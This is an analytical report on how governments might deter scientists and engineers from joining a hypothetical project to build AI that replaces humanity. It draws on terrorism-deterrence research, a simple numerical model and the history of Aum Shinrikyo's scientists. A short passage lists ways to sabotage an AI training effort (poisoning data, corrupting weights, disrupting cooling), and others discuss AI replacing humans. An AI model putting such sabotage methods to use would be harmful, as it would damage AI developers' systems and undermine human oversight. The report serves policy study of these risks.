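# Deterring the technical specialists an apocalyptic AI project would need to recruit

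## What an apocalyptic AI project is, and why its staff matter

An apocalyptic AI project is an organised effort to build or use artificial intelligence (AI) in order to bring about human extinction or replacement, or one whose leaders would welcome that result. Its leaders set its aims and hold them as ends in themselves. Its specialists are scientists and engineers whose skills the project needs but who do not set its aims. Governments and employers can discourage people from dangerous work in several ways, including prison, sanctions, the end of a career and the offer of a better job. A leader who wants humanity to end may ignore all of these, but they may still deter the specialists, and the project may be impossible without them.

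People in and around the AI industry use "replacement" for different futures. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), separates people who want AI systems to take humanity's place from people who want humans to turn themselves into something else, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres criticizes both camps and complains that the label "AI successionism" hides how many of those who hope to upload their minds also expect the biological species to be replaced. A workable test is whether a project's success would leave a place for people who want no part in the change. If it would not, the project counts as apocalyptic, whatever successor its leader has in mind. A clinic that fits volunteers with brain implants does not count, and neither does a plan for a benevolent AI to govern living humans, even if most people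 would dislike it.

### The record as of late 2026

Some people with influence openly welcome human replacement. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 on how to create a "Worthy Successor", meaning an AI so far beyond humans that people ought to want it to take over. The organiser, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, told the audience that trying to preserve the species as it is would be silly. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Attendance does not prove agreement, since one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should stay a tool. But afterwards a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he could accept it if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit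 would live on.

Better-known figures have made similar remarks. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible), has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026), many readers took this as an endorsement of replacing humanity. The post doesn't specify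 whether any humans survive, and Musk took the human side in the 2015 argument with Page, who accused him of "speciesism" for it.

Nobody has counted these people, but two people close to the scene have given their impressions. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that few hold the belief but that they sit in "stations of great influence". Shapiro (2026), a former believer, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that the number of people voicing it is growing but still small.

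Accepting an outcome is also different from wanting it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* groups together ideologies that present the replacement of humans by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable, but a person who finds it inevitable need not desire it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected AI to rule over humanity for good. He said he did not prefer this but saw no alternative, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. He is not an apocalyptic leader, but he could still end up as a specialist on a project he dislikes, because someone who thinks a result will come anyway has one less reason to refuse the work. Fear of prison or a better offer might still dissuade him.

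These writers describe advocates, a symposium and private opinions, but no organisation that recruited scientists or engineers to end or replace humanity. This is weak evidence that no such project exists, because the writers were covering a public subculture and a project with this aim would have strong reason to hide it.

The wider half of the definition, which covers leaders who would welcome the result, is harder to apply. Verdon runs a company that aims to build the world's most efficient computers, and Page helped to found one of the largest AI developers. A slogan or a remark at a party does not establish what a leader would do, let alone that his company is working toward that result, and Vox reports no such purpose for either company. The clear cases are therefore hypothetical, and evidence about how their staff would behave has to come from related cases. One is Aum Shinrikyo, a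 Japanese religious movement with trained scientists among its members, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### The apocalyptic residual

Nobody has documented an apocalyptic AI project. The usual reason to worry about one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he observes that human motives vary widely and that a few actors would "destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". He calls these actors the apocalyptic residual. The term is part of his larger hypothesis that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventive policing and at governing the world together. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more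 than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what would happen would destroy many cities there, even if possessing the materials were punished by on-the-spot execution. Threats would not prevent this, because some of these people cannot be deterred and need no help. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calls such technologies "recipes for ruin", meaning that they are cheap, simple to follow and almost impossible to govern. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but does not claim to know whether such recipes exist. Bostrom also regards the question as open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

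An AI project that needs skilled staff differs from Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb, which one person could build alone. Bostrom points out that the more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be in order to endanger civilisation, so an AI that could end humanity might be a threat even if building it took a hundred experts. But someone in the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, would have to recruit those experts mostly from outside the residual, which is small by assumption. According to Bostrom, many people outside it act to a substantial degree out of self-interest, such as a desire for money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A court can take those things away, and a rival employer can offer more of them.

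The argument depends on what motivates the recruits, and scientists are not moved by self-interest alone. Nielsen admits that he feels drawn to proving that a recipe for ruin is possible because the puzzle is so interesting, and he urges scientists to resist that attraction. Fear of a rival can also draw scientists in. Many who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, justified their part in it by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom recalls that they carried on after Germany's defeat. Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, argued unsuccessfully for demonstrating the weapon over an unpopulated area. The Manhattan Project's purpose was nothing like that of an apocalyptic project, but it shows that specialists can disagree strongly with those who direct them, and that their disagreement may have little effect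 once the technology exists.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to penalize whoever commits it. A bus company uses it when it fines passengers without tickets, and a would-be fare dodger weighs the chance of meeting an inspector against the price of the ride. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. An underground station uses it when it installs floor-to-ceiling gates, which hardly anyone tries to climb, whatever the fine.

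Deterrence relies on an adversary who can perceive threats, weigh costs and change behaviour to avoid punishment, as Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They are discussing a rogue AI outside human control, which they doubt would meet these conditions, but the same conditions apply to deterring people.

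An apocalyptic leader perceives threats, but a man who counts his own death as part of success will not give much weight to a prison sentence. Deterrence by denial has a better chance with him, since even he has reason not to spend ten years on something that cannot work.

A specialist who wants a salary, a reputation and a long life can weigh consequences in the ordinary way. Threats may still fail to deter him if nobody has told him what the project is for, because he may not realize they are meant for him. Or he may understand a threat but be unable to act on it, because the group has involved him in crimes that make leaving dangerous. Deterrence by denial also works on him, perhaps more strongly than on the leader, because few people with a choice of employers want to join a venture that is bound to fail.

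### Why the existing literature is about states

Most current writing on deterrence and AI is about a different adversary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seeks dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project before it is complete. The escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state expects this response and so has reason to hold back. The scheme is mostly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. Near the top of the ladder, states also threaten punishment against assets unrelated to AI.

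Hendrycks and his co-authors say outright that MAIM does not cover fanatics, because it requires that destabilising AI capabilities be "restricted to rational actors". Terrorists and other rogue actors are less predictable, so the paper proposes limiting what they can do instead of trying to change what they intend. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, guard the trained parameters of powerful models against theft, and have companies build in safeguards against misuse. These measures could hinder an apocalyptic AI project, but they control chips, parameters and models, and hardly address the people the project would need to put those things to use.

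The field's more recent agenda has the same focus. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, who placed a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important tasks. The strategy would use responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI.

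Generous and colleagues also write mostly about states and rogue AI. As of November 2025, they saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society, which would justify this emphasis. They add that this may reflect only the technology available at the time.

Staff appear in this literature as a security weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues list "well-placed or extorted insiders" among the means of sabotaging a rival's training data or model. Gekker and colleagues want government-backed background checks for people with access to sensitive AI systems, as Bostrom does for workers in some biological laboratories. Such vetting keeps dangerous people out of legitimate laboratories but does not stop a capable person with a clean record from joining a dangerous one. The discussions of deterrence in these works do not address how to dissuade such a person.

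### The work a project would need done

"Specialist" covers several jobs. Researchers devise and test methods for training a model, and judge which ideas deserve an expensive trial. Training engineers run the learning process across thousands of chips for weeks or months and diagnose the problem when it stalls. Data specialists gather, clean and commission the text, code and worked examples that the model learns from. Hardware engineers obtain the chips and keep them running, along with their power, cooling and networks. Security staff protect the code and the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, from theft and tampering. In a covert project, they would also have to keep the authorities from noticing it.

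Hendrycks and colleagues list similar sabotage options: poisoning the data, corrupting the weights, disrupting the software that copes with faulty chips, and undermining the cooling. They note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without interference, which suggests why experienced staff are valuable. A project does not need many people in every one of these specialties. One that started from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could skip most of the large-scale training. Nearly all the tasks are the same as those at an ordinary AI company, so specialists might learn little about the leader's purpose from their daily work.

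Writers disagree about how much leverage the need for staff gives to anyone trying to stop such a project. The most hopeful think threats and better offers can turn specialists away even when nothing will move the leader. Others, drawing on Aum Shinrikyo, argue that a group can draw its specialists in gradually until belief and shared guilt make them as hard to deter as the leader. A third group holds that a shortage of skill, especially the kind people learn only by practice and from one another, stops most such projects before anyone needs to threaten their staff. Still others expect AI systems to take over so much of the researchers' work that a leader will need few recruits or none.

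## The view that specialists can be deterred even when leaders cannot

The view that specialists can be deterred even when leaders cannot grew out of a debate about terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose perpetrators had set out to die, President George W. Bush's administration declared that traditional deterrence would not work against a terrorist enemy. Several researchers replied that it could still work on some people in a terrorist group, though not on others. A large attack takes money, recruits and supplies, and some of the people who provide them care more about keeping their wealth and staying out of prison than about the cause. An apocalyptic AI project might contain a similar mixture of people.

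### A terrorist group as a system

RAND, an American policy research institute, studied for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, what al-Qaeda's members value and how the United States could threaten it. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) found that the answer depends on the member. They treat al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, recruiters, financiers, suppliers and preachers, along with the states and populations that support them. They thought Osama bin Laden might feel he had nothing to lose, and that killing or imprisoning him offered the most promise. But some of the wealthy men who paid for his operations had comfortable lives at home, families and prestige, all of which a government could take away.

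Davis and Jenkins propose different threats for different roles in a terrorist group. Financiers should fear losing their wealth, and both they and the logisticians should fear prison, death and dishonour. A suicide attacker does not fear death but does not want to waste it, so the useful threat is a greater risk that the mission will fail. Davis and Jenkins advise asking under what circumstances a given effort might influence a particular person to do or refrain from a particular thing, rather than whether al-Qaeda as a whole can be deterred. They apply this even to hardened terrorist leaders, who age, change their associates and sometimes retire, though Davis and Jenkins thought it very unlikely that bin Laden would.

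The roles they list do not include scientists. Extending their argument to AI specialists is an inference that depends on specialists being like financiers, who supply something the leader needs but want an ordinary life for themselves.

The RAND researchers Davis and Jenkins had also called deterrence "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva quote this as an example of the view they oppose. The disagreement is partly about words. Davis and Jenkins wanted a broader term, influence, that covered everything from winning people over with rewards to crushing one group as a lesson to others. Trager and Zagorcheva include rewards in deterrence itself, by combining a threat with an offer of something better if the person holds back.

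Trager and Zagorcheva sort terrorist groups by how far members put political goals above life, liberty, property and social standing, and by whether the state making the threat could tolerate some of those goals. Even very committed groups may respond if the state threatens the cause itself. For example, an insurgent movement fighting a local war might refuse to help al-Qaeda if the United States stays out of that war. But this requires some overlap between what the two sides want. When their preferences are exactly opposed, Trager and Zagorcheva say, deterrence is impossible, except that a group may hold back for a while to prepare a larger strike. A leader who wants humanity to end has no comparable limited aim that a government could agree to tolerate, so deterrence would have to work on the less committed people around him.

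Trager and Zagorcheva also think threats work best early. Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting for the September 11 attacks in Hamburg in 1996, and over the next five years he and his associates had to arrange money, visas, housing and flight lessons. At each stage, a participant weighs the risk of detection and punishment against the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. At the start that chance is small, so a lighter punishment or a lower risk of capture can be enough to deter him. The same would apply to a new AI project, since a researcher approached in its first year would have good reason to doubt that it would succeed. Trager and Zagorcheva admit, however, that the early stages are often the hardest to detect.

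Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way terrorist groups are organised. Even fanatical leaders have to recruit, train, arm and fund followers, and a state can impose penalties at each of these points.

The evidence for this view is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Trager and Zagorcheva note that the CIA and financial investigators announced in November 2002 that they had traced tens of millions of dollars flowing to al-Qaeda, mostly from Saudi sources. This suggests that a state can find financiers when it makes the effort, which it must be able to do for its threats to be credible. It does not show that other donors then withheld their money. Wilner concedes that this difficulty is general, since nothing happens when deterrence succeeds, and it is hard to prove why.

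### A specialist's choice in numbers

The argument can be written as one inequality. A specialist joins a project if

w + v − p·s > o

Here w is what the project gives him, including pay, interesting problems and company, and v is the value he places on its cause. The chance of punishment is p and its severity is s, so p·s is the punishment he expects on average. His outside option, o, is the best life and work he could have without the project. The inequality is much cruder than the models Davis (2012) uses in *Toward an Analytic Basis for Influence Strategy in Counterterrorism* to examine why individuals take part in terrorism and which of their motives outsiders might influence. But it is enough to show why a threat can deter one person but not another.

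The following numbers are invented. Suppose that w is 25, s is 50 and o is 20 for everyone, while v, the value a person places on the cause, is 5 for the specialist and 1,000 for the leader.

| Who decides | Chance of punishment (p) | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1 | 25 + 5 − 5 = 25 | 20 | Joins |
| Specialist | 0.3 | 25 + 5 − 15 = 15 | 20 | Stays out |
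| Leader | 0.1 | 25 + 1,000 − 5 = 1,020 | 20 | Joins |
| Leader | 0.3 | 25 + 1,000 − 15 = 1,010 | 20 | Joins |

At a p of 0.2, the specialist is indifferent between joining and staying out, since both are worth 20 to him. Getting him to that point doesn't require changing his views on the survival of humanity, because the cause was never his main reason for joining. Keeping the leader out at a p of 0.3 would take a penalty above 3,350, about a hundred times the penalty that would stop the specialist.

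A better job offer can deter a specialist, as a threat can. If p stays at 0.1, a rival employer could remove his reason to join by raising his outside option from 20 to 25. Police could do the same by doubling his risk of punishment. The severity and certainty of punishment are also interchangeable in the formula, but they seem not to be in practice, since criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity.

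Trager and Zagorcheva's point about early stages affects v, because if the project serves the cause only by succeeding, v should be multiplied by the chance of success. A leader who gives his project one chance in a hundred would count his 1,000 as 10. At a p of 0.3, joining would be worth 20 to him, no more than staying out. Deterrence by denial could therefore stop him in principle, but he would have to be very pessimistic, and founders of grand projects seldom are. For the specialist, doubts about the project's success take away 5 at most. He could lose more through w, if a failing venture cannot pay him or leaves him with no results to show his next employer.

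The case for deterring specialists is strongest for jobs that few people can do, because otherwise the project can replace anyone who is turned away. Trager and Zagorcheva concede in a footnote that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only when people willing to fill their roles are scarce, and that this was often true only to a limited degree in the terrorist networks of their time. An AI project might be more vulnerable. Suppose the project needs ten people with a certain skill, and 200 people have that skill and would join if nobody threatened them. Threats that keep away 90% of them still leave 20. If only 50 such people exist, the same threats leave five, half the number the project needs.

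### After a first crime

The calculation changes once a specialist has joined and taken part in a crime, because he now faces punishment whether he stays or leaves. Staying is still worth w + v − p·s. Leaving is worth o − p·s − r, where r is the harm he expects from the group if he leaves. The expected punishment, p·s, is the same either way, so the choice depends only on whether w + v is greater than o − r.

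At a p of 0.3, staying is worth 15 and leaving is worth 5 − r, so he stays even if the group would let him go unharmed. Raising p or s now makes him worse off without giving him a reason to leave, even though the same threat would have kept him from joining. A group can create this situation deliberately through binding, which means involving members in crimes that make leaving dangerous, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Davis and Jenkins saw a related problem in violent movements generally, where disillusioned members often have no easy way out and leaders who urge restraint risk being killed as traitors.

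An amnesty removes the punishment for those who leave and keeps it for those who stay. Leaving is then worth 20 − r and staying is worth 15, so the specialist leaves if r is below 5. The amnesty also makes policing useful again, because if the police raise p to 0.5, the value of staying falls to 5 and he leaves as long as r is below 15. Protecting defectors from the group would lower r.

The punishment cancels out exactly only if it is the same whether the specialist stays or leaves. Courts can make staying worse by adding punishment for each further crime. If staying would raise s from 50 to 90, staying would be worth 3 and leaving 5 − r, so he would leave if r were below 2, even without an amnesty. Courts cannot do this if the first crime already carries the heaviest sentence the law allows. Leaving might also change his chance of punishment, since it may bring him to the attention of police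 who had never heard of him.

An amnesty works only if the specialist believes in it. Trager and Zagorcheva hold that deterrence requires both a credible threat and a credible promise not to carry it out if the person complies. Wilner observes that someone who expects punishment even after complying has little reason to comply. He doubts that al-Qaeda's leaders, whom the United States had vowed to crush, could have believed that American forces would stop hunting them if they gave up terrorism. He also points out that holding back can bring harm of its own, which the punishment must outweigh.

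An amnesty that helps members leave can also encourage others to join, because they can plan on using it. If a specialist who is still deciding whether to join thinks he has an even chance of using an amnesty before the police find him, his expected punishment at a p of 0.3 falls from 15 to 7.5. Joining is then worth 22.5, compared with 20 for staying out. A government could reduce this effect by offering amnesty briefly and only to people who joined before it was announced.

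### Financiers and scientists

The strongest example in this literature is the financier, who is unusually easy to deter because he lives outside the group and keeps his house, his business and his friends. He can stop sending money and carry on with his life much as before. A scientist who moves into a closed community may be harder to deter. He might have given up his job and lost touch with the people who would have helped him find another, and he might hear about the outside world mainly from the leader.

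The model can include these differences without assuming any crime. Suppose that two years inside have cut the specialist's outside option from 20 to 10 and raised the value he places on the cause from 5 to 15. Staying is now worth 40 before any punishment, so the chance of punishment would have to exceed 0.6 for him to leave, compared with 0.2 when he was first deciding whether to join. He might also misjudge that chance. Davis and Jenkins write that some terrorists live in "an introverted, closed universe" and tolerate beliefs that conflict drastically with obvious facts. A specialist who believes the leader's assurances about the police may not take police threats seriously.

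This is a serious objection to treating a group's resident scientists like its donors. But Davis and Jenkins also describe how someone becomes a terrorist. He grows disaffected, meets people with interesting ideas and perhaps does small jobs for the group before it recruits him, trains him and bonds him to others like him. Davis and Jenkins see opportunities to intervene at every stage. A government that wanted to reach specialists would do best to act before the bonding, while they still have good options elsewhere and care little about the cause.

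Some people who work for an AI project might never reach the later stages. A chip dealer, a contractor who prepares data or an engineer who goes home every evening would be in much the same position as the financier, with other customers or employers and no attachment to the leader. The same threats might deter them for years. The objection applies more strongly to the researchers closest to the leader, if the project houses them and isolates them from everyone else.

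### Whether effective threats would be too harsh

Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, accepts that some members of terrorist networks can be deterred in theory but argues that the necessary threats would be intolerable in practice. States that support terrorists would have to expect the overthrow of their governments and, in some cases, nuclear retaliation. Individuals would have to expect death, even if they only supplied money or logistics. To reach suicide bombers, the United States would have to threaten their families. Fisher gives an example from the Israeli general Doron Almog. In 2003, an Israeli agent telephoned a merchant in Gaza and told him that his son was preparing a suicide bombing, and that if the son went ahead, Israel would demolish the family's home and cut off all trade with the father's company. The father talked his son out of it.

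Fisher thinks such threats could work but that many people would find them morally repugnant. He concludes that America's scruples prevent it from deterring terrorists, because its enemies know it would not carry them out.

Fisher's list is harsh partly because he has in mind people who are willing to die. A court can take little from such people, so he looks for something else to threaten. In the worked example, any expected punishment above 10 keeps the uncommitted specialist out, and a prison sentence may be enough if he thinks it reasonably likely. Prison is also a more believable threat than the overthrow of a government, because ordinary courts regularly send people there. But prosecution requires a law that the work breaks, and a researcher who trains a model for a leader with a secret purpose may break none until late in the project.

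Fisher's objection is stronger against measures aimed at people who have already committed. After two years inside, the specialist in the example would leave only if his expected punishment exceeded 30, three times the level that would have kept him from joining. A government that failed to deter him early would be tempted to make its threats harsher.

A government might also be tempted to accept weaker evidence. Fisher expects that a government trying to stop states from supplying weapons of mass destruction would have to retaliate without being sure who had supplied them. Davis and Jenkins similarly recommend that the United States announce that it will act on "reasonable" evidence, and even on some assumptions, about who is helping terrorists obtain such weapons. In other respects they are more cautious. They would withhold travel and business privileges from terrorists' families instead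 of attacking them, and they consider indefinite detention in isolation without a lawyer completely unacceptable.

Lower standards of proof would endanger staff at ordinary AI companies, who do much the same daily work. Lower standards would also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the authorities raise p to 0.3 for people who join but, through careless investigation, also create a 0.15 chance of punishing a specialist who stays out. Joining is still worth 15, but the risk of wrongful punishment reduces the value of staying out by 7.5, to 12.5, so he joins.

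## How Aum Shinrikyo's scientists became impossible to deter

The specialist in the worked example has not joined yet, so he can weigh his pay and the risk of prison against another job. Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, suggests that the leader of an apocalyptic project might never have to recruit anyone in that position. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, gathered believers, some of whom had degrees in chemistry, physics or medicine, and gave them criminal work months or years after they had left their jobs and families for him. On this view, a threat that might have stopped a recruit when he was a graduate student is unlikely to deter him by the time the project needs him.

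Bleek adds in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that crime made this worse, because members of the inner circle who had broken one law seem to have found it easier to break another and harder to leave the group.

Asahara started a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and soon claimed that he could prevent the end of the world by training 30,000 monks and nuns. By late 1988 he was promising to save only his own followers. After he and his candidates lost badly in the parliamentary election of February 1990, he tried to bring the catastrophe about. He expected his followers to survive it, so Aum, unlike a project aimed at human extinction, did not ask its scientists to work toward the death of everyone they cared about.

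### Interviews with prisoners

Most of the evidence about the scientists' motives comes from *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing Aum members in Tokyo in 2008. By May 2012 he and his co-authors had held 25 interviews, 20 of them with two men, the chemist Masami Tsuchiya and the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa. Both men also wrote to the team.

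The prison limited conversations to half an hour at first and later an hour, and it did not permit recordings. The conversations mixed Japanese and English, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological weapons programme, refused to talk to them. An assassin had killed Hideo Murai, Asahara's second in command, in April 1995. The researchers therefore had to rely on other people's memories and earlier reports for two of the four scientists whose careers matter most here.

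Danzig and colleagues admit that the prisoners had a reason to say they had merely followed orders. They still believe that many were honest, because the interviews took place long after the guilty verdicts and the men often admitted responsibility without being asked. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Nakagawa's death sentence did not become final until 2011, according to Japan Today's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016), and eight of his nine interviews took place before then.

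A second problem is that the researchers talked mainly to people who had stayed in the group to the end, because they wanted to know how a terrorist group develops weapons. A chemist who attended one meeting, felt uneasy and went home would not be in the study. The study can show how the people who stayed became hard to deter, but not how many others the group frightened off.

### Four scientists and what they gave up

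Murai studied physics at Osaka University, where he researched X-rays from objects in space, and then worked in research and development at Kobe Steel. After two years the job bored him, and he became fascinated by Aum's writings on yoga and psychic powers. He took his wife to Nepal for their honeymoon, and in 1987, after they returned, he resigned and became a monk.

Endo trained at an agricultural and veterinary university and was studying genes related to AIDS at Kyoto University when he joined in 1987. He gave up his doctoral research and became a monk the next year. His original motive is unknown because he stayed silent, but Danzig and colleagues found plenty of evidence that he was ambitious inside the group. He proposed the ceremony in which new members paid thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood, and he owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and his success in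 raising money. When Tsuchiya's chemical weapons began to overshadow his biological ones, Endo insisted on using his own in the same attack so he could claim some of the credit.

Nakagawa was a medical student in Kyoto who fell into altered states of consciousness without any training, which confused him. He joined Aum in February 1988, hoping to understand these experiences. After qualifying that spring, he worked for about a year as a junior doctor. He became a monk on 31 August 1989, and Asahara made him his personal physician.

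Tsuchiya had also been looking for an explanation. As a child he had feelings of déjà vu that his teacher could not explain. In 1986, after he and his girlfriend separated, he injured himself and felt the grief disappear, and then the physical pain. In April 1989 a friend took him to an Aum meditation hall, where he had an out-of-body experience while looking at a photograph of Asahara. He took a master's degree in chemistry at the University of Tsukuba but stopped attending in June 1990. When his parents found out a year later, they locked him up. He escaped and became a monk in September 1991.

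Danzig and colleagues compiled biographies and a chronology that show how long each man had been a monk before he took part in a crime.

| Scientist | Became a monk | First crime on record | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murai | 1987 | Burning the body of a follower who had died in training, autumn 1988 | About a year |
| Endo | 1988 | Preparing a toxin for attacks on the public, spring 1990 | About two years |
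| Nakagawa | August 1989 | Murder of a lawyer and his family, November 1989 | Nine weeks |
| Tsuchiya | September 1991 | Making nerve agent for an attempted murder, autumn 1993 | About two years |

Tsuchiya's first crime is harder to date than those of the other scientists. In June 1993 Murai told him that Aum faced a chemical attack and asked him to work out how to identify the poisons. He made his first small sample of poison gas that summer, when Japanese law did not yet ban making it. He says he did not know the purpose of the larger batch he made that autumn.

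None of the four seems to have joined in order to make weapons, and they were already loyal to Asahara when he came to need their expertise. Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum tended to assign each task to whichever trusted follower seemed most nearly qualified, which left it short of suitable skills.

Aum also sought out soldiers, police officers and employees of technology companies for their skills or access, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a statement by American investigators who visited Japan five months after the subway attack. Police found the names of dozens of members who worked for large electronics and chemical firms. Former members told the investigators that about 100 serving or retired soldiers had joined, though the armed forces admitted to only 20. Many of these recruits still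 had a salary and a career to lose, which made them more like the financiers in the terrorism literature than like Tsuchiya. The case for giving up on deterrence is therefore weaker for them.

Many of the resident scientists had also had good prospects. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant*, a court reporter's account from 2015, describes a physicist with a postgraduate degree and an offer of a research job at a leading company. He did not intend to enter Aum full time until Asahara asked him who would save the world if young people like him refused. He turned down the job, broke with a close family and, six years later, released sarin on the subway. No employer could match the chance to save humanity that Asahara was offering him.

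### Why Tsuchiya joined

Tsuchiya matters most of the four because he made the nerve agent that worked. The Senate investigators write that he "reportedly" joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. If so, he was an ordinary specialist, and another laboratory might have recruited him by offering better facilities. Danzig and colleagues write that he joined because of a religious experience, and research facilities play no part in their account.

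The evidence for the first version is weak. The Senate staff took it from a list of leading members in the *Japan Times*, and other entries on that list conflict with the later biographies. For example, the list credits Kiyohide Hayakawa, who ran the group's construction work, with a master's degree in architecture from Osaka University, but Danzig and colleagues say he studied landscape planning at a different university.

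The dates also make it less likely that Tsuchiya joined Aum to get a laboratory. He stopped attending his university, and so gave up its laboratories, 15 months before he moved into Aum. He then spent his first year as a monk on religious training. Murai set up a laboratory for him in November 1992, 14 months after he became a monk and three and a half years after his first visit to Aum.

Tsuchiya gave his account in prison some 15 years after his arrest, and a man convicted of making poison gas might prefer people to think he had joined Aum for enlightenment. But a witness with no reason to flatter him supports his account. For *Cult attraction*, Ito (2015) interviewed a former member whose father, Hiroyuki Nagaoka, led an association of followers' families. A few years before the subway attack, Tsuchiya's relatives were holding him away from the group, and the former member spent weeks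 there talking to him for up to ten hours a day. Tsuchiya remained impassive and later returned to Aum. Ito describes a facility in Ibaraki Prefecture, whereas Danzig and colleagues say the parents confined him at home, but the two accounts probably describe the same episode. A man who mainly wanted better equipment would have had little reason to hold out for so long.

The laboratory may still have helped keep him in Aum. Once he had it, Murai gave him one research project after another, which a chemist might well enjoy. By then, however, any rival employer would have had to reach him inside a closed community whose members had renounced their old lives.

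### From a concealed death to the death penalty

Aum's senior followers first became bound to the group through an accidental death. In September 1988 a follower drowned during religious training, while Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion. According to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara called together his senior followers, including Murai, told them that publicity would damage the movement and asked for their opinions. Nobody objected to hiding the death. Murai, Hayakawa and another senior follower, Kazuaki Okazaki, burned the body, and Hayakawa and Okazaki scattered the ashes in a lake. Illegally disposing of a body was a minor offence compared with what followed, but by asking everyone's opinion Asahara had made each of them party to the decision.

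The dead man's friend Shuji Taguchi had seen what happened, and in February 1989 he decided to leave the cult. Asahara had him tied up in a shipping container and sent five men, Murai among them, to find out whether he still meant to go. When they reported that he did, Asahara ordered them to kill him, and they strangled him. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists the case as the murder of a follower who intended to leave.

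One of the killers, Toshihiro Ouchi, later testified that Asahara always used several people for a crime. They watched one another, and each assumed somebody else would object if the order was wrong. Danzig and colleagues think the murder strengthened the ties between the men. It also taught all five what might happen to anyone who tried to leave. Two months later Asahara preached that an enlightened person may kill someone with bad karma to secure him a better rebirth. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* notes that Aum called this *poa* and applied the term to Taguchi's murder.

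That autumn Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum members, told the group he would make his complaints public. Asahara sent six men, including Murai and Nakagawa, to kill him. In the early hours of 4 November 1989 they murdered Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son in their home. Danzig and colleagues suspect that Nakagawa, who had been a monk for only nine weeks, was there because of his medical training. They also cite a report that some of the planners were eager to take part to prove their loyalty and rise in the group.

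A few days later Asahara called the killers into a room, where a senior aide read aloud the criminal law that applied to such acts. The penalty was death. Nobody mentioned Sakamoto, but the men understood that the law applied to them. Asahara was using a penalty meant to discourage the crime to discourage them from confessing to it. Each man now faced the heaviest sentence whether he stayed or left.

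Nakagawa became nervous and depressed. Murai told Asahara, who had Nakagawa locked in a cell barely large enough to lie down in. For a month, videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night, and Nakagawa saw only the two people who brought him food. He told the researchers in 2010 that he had come out mentally stable and that the month had built up his trust in Asahara. When they asked whether any later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately none had.

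His description of his own mind can't be checked, but there is good evidence that Aum confined people in this way. Another former member drew a similar cell for the researchers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Sect Uses Pain to Impel Faith* reported in 1995 that followers who tried to leave had been shut in cargo containers, sometimes in handcuffs.

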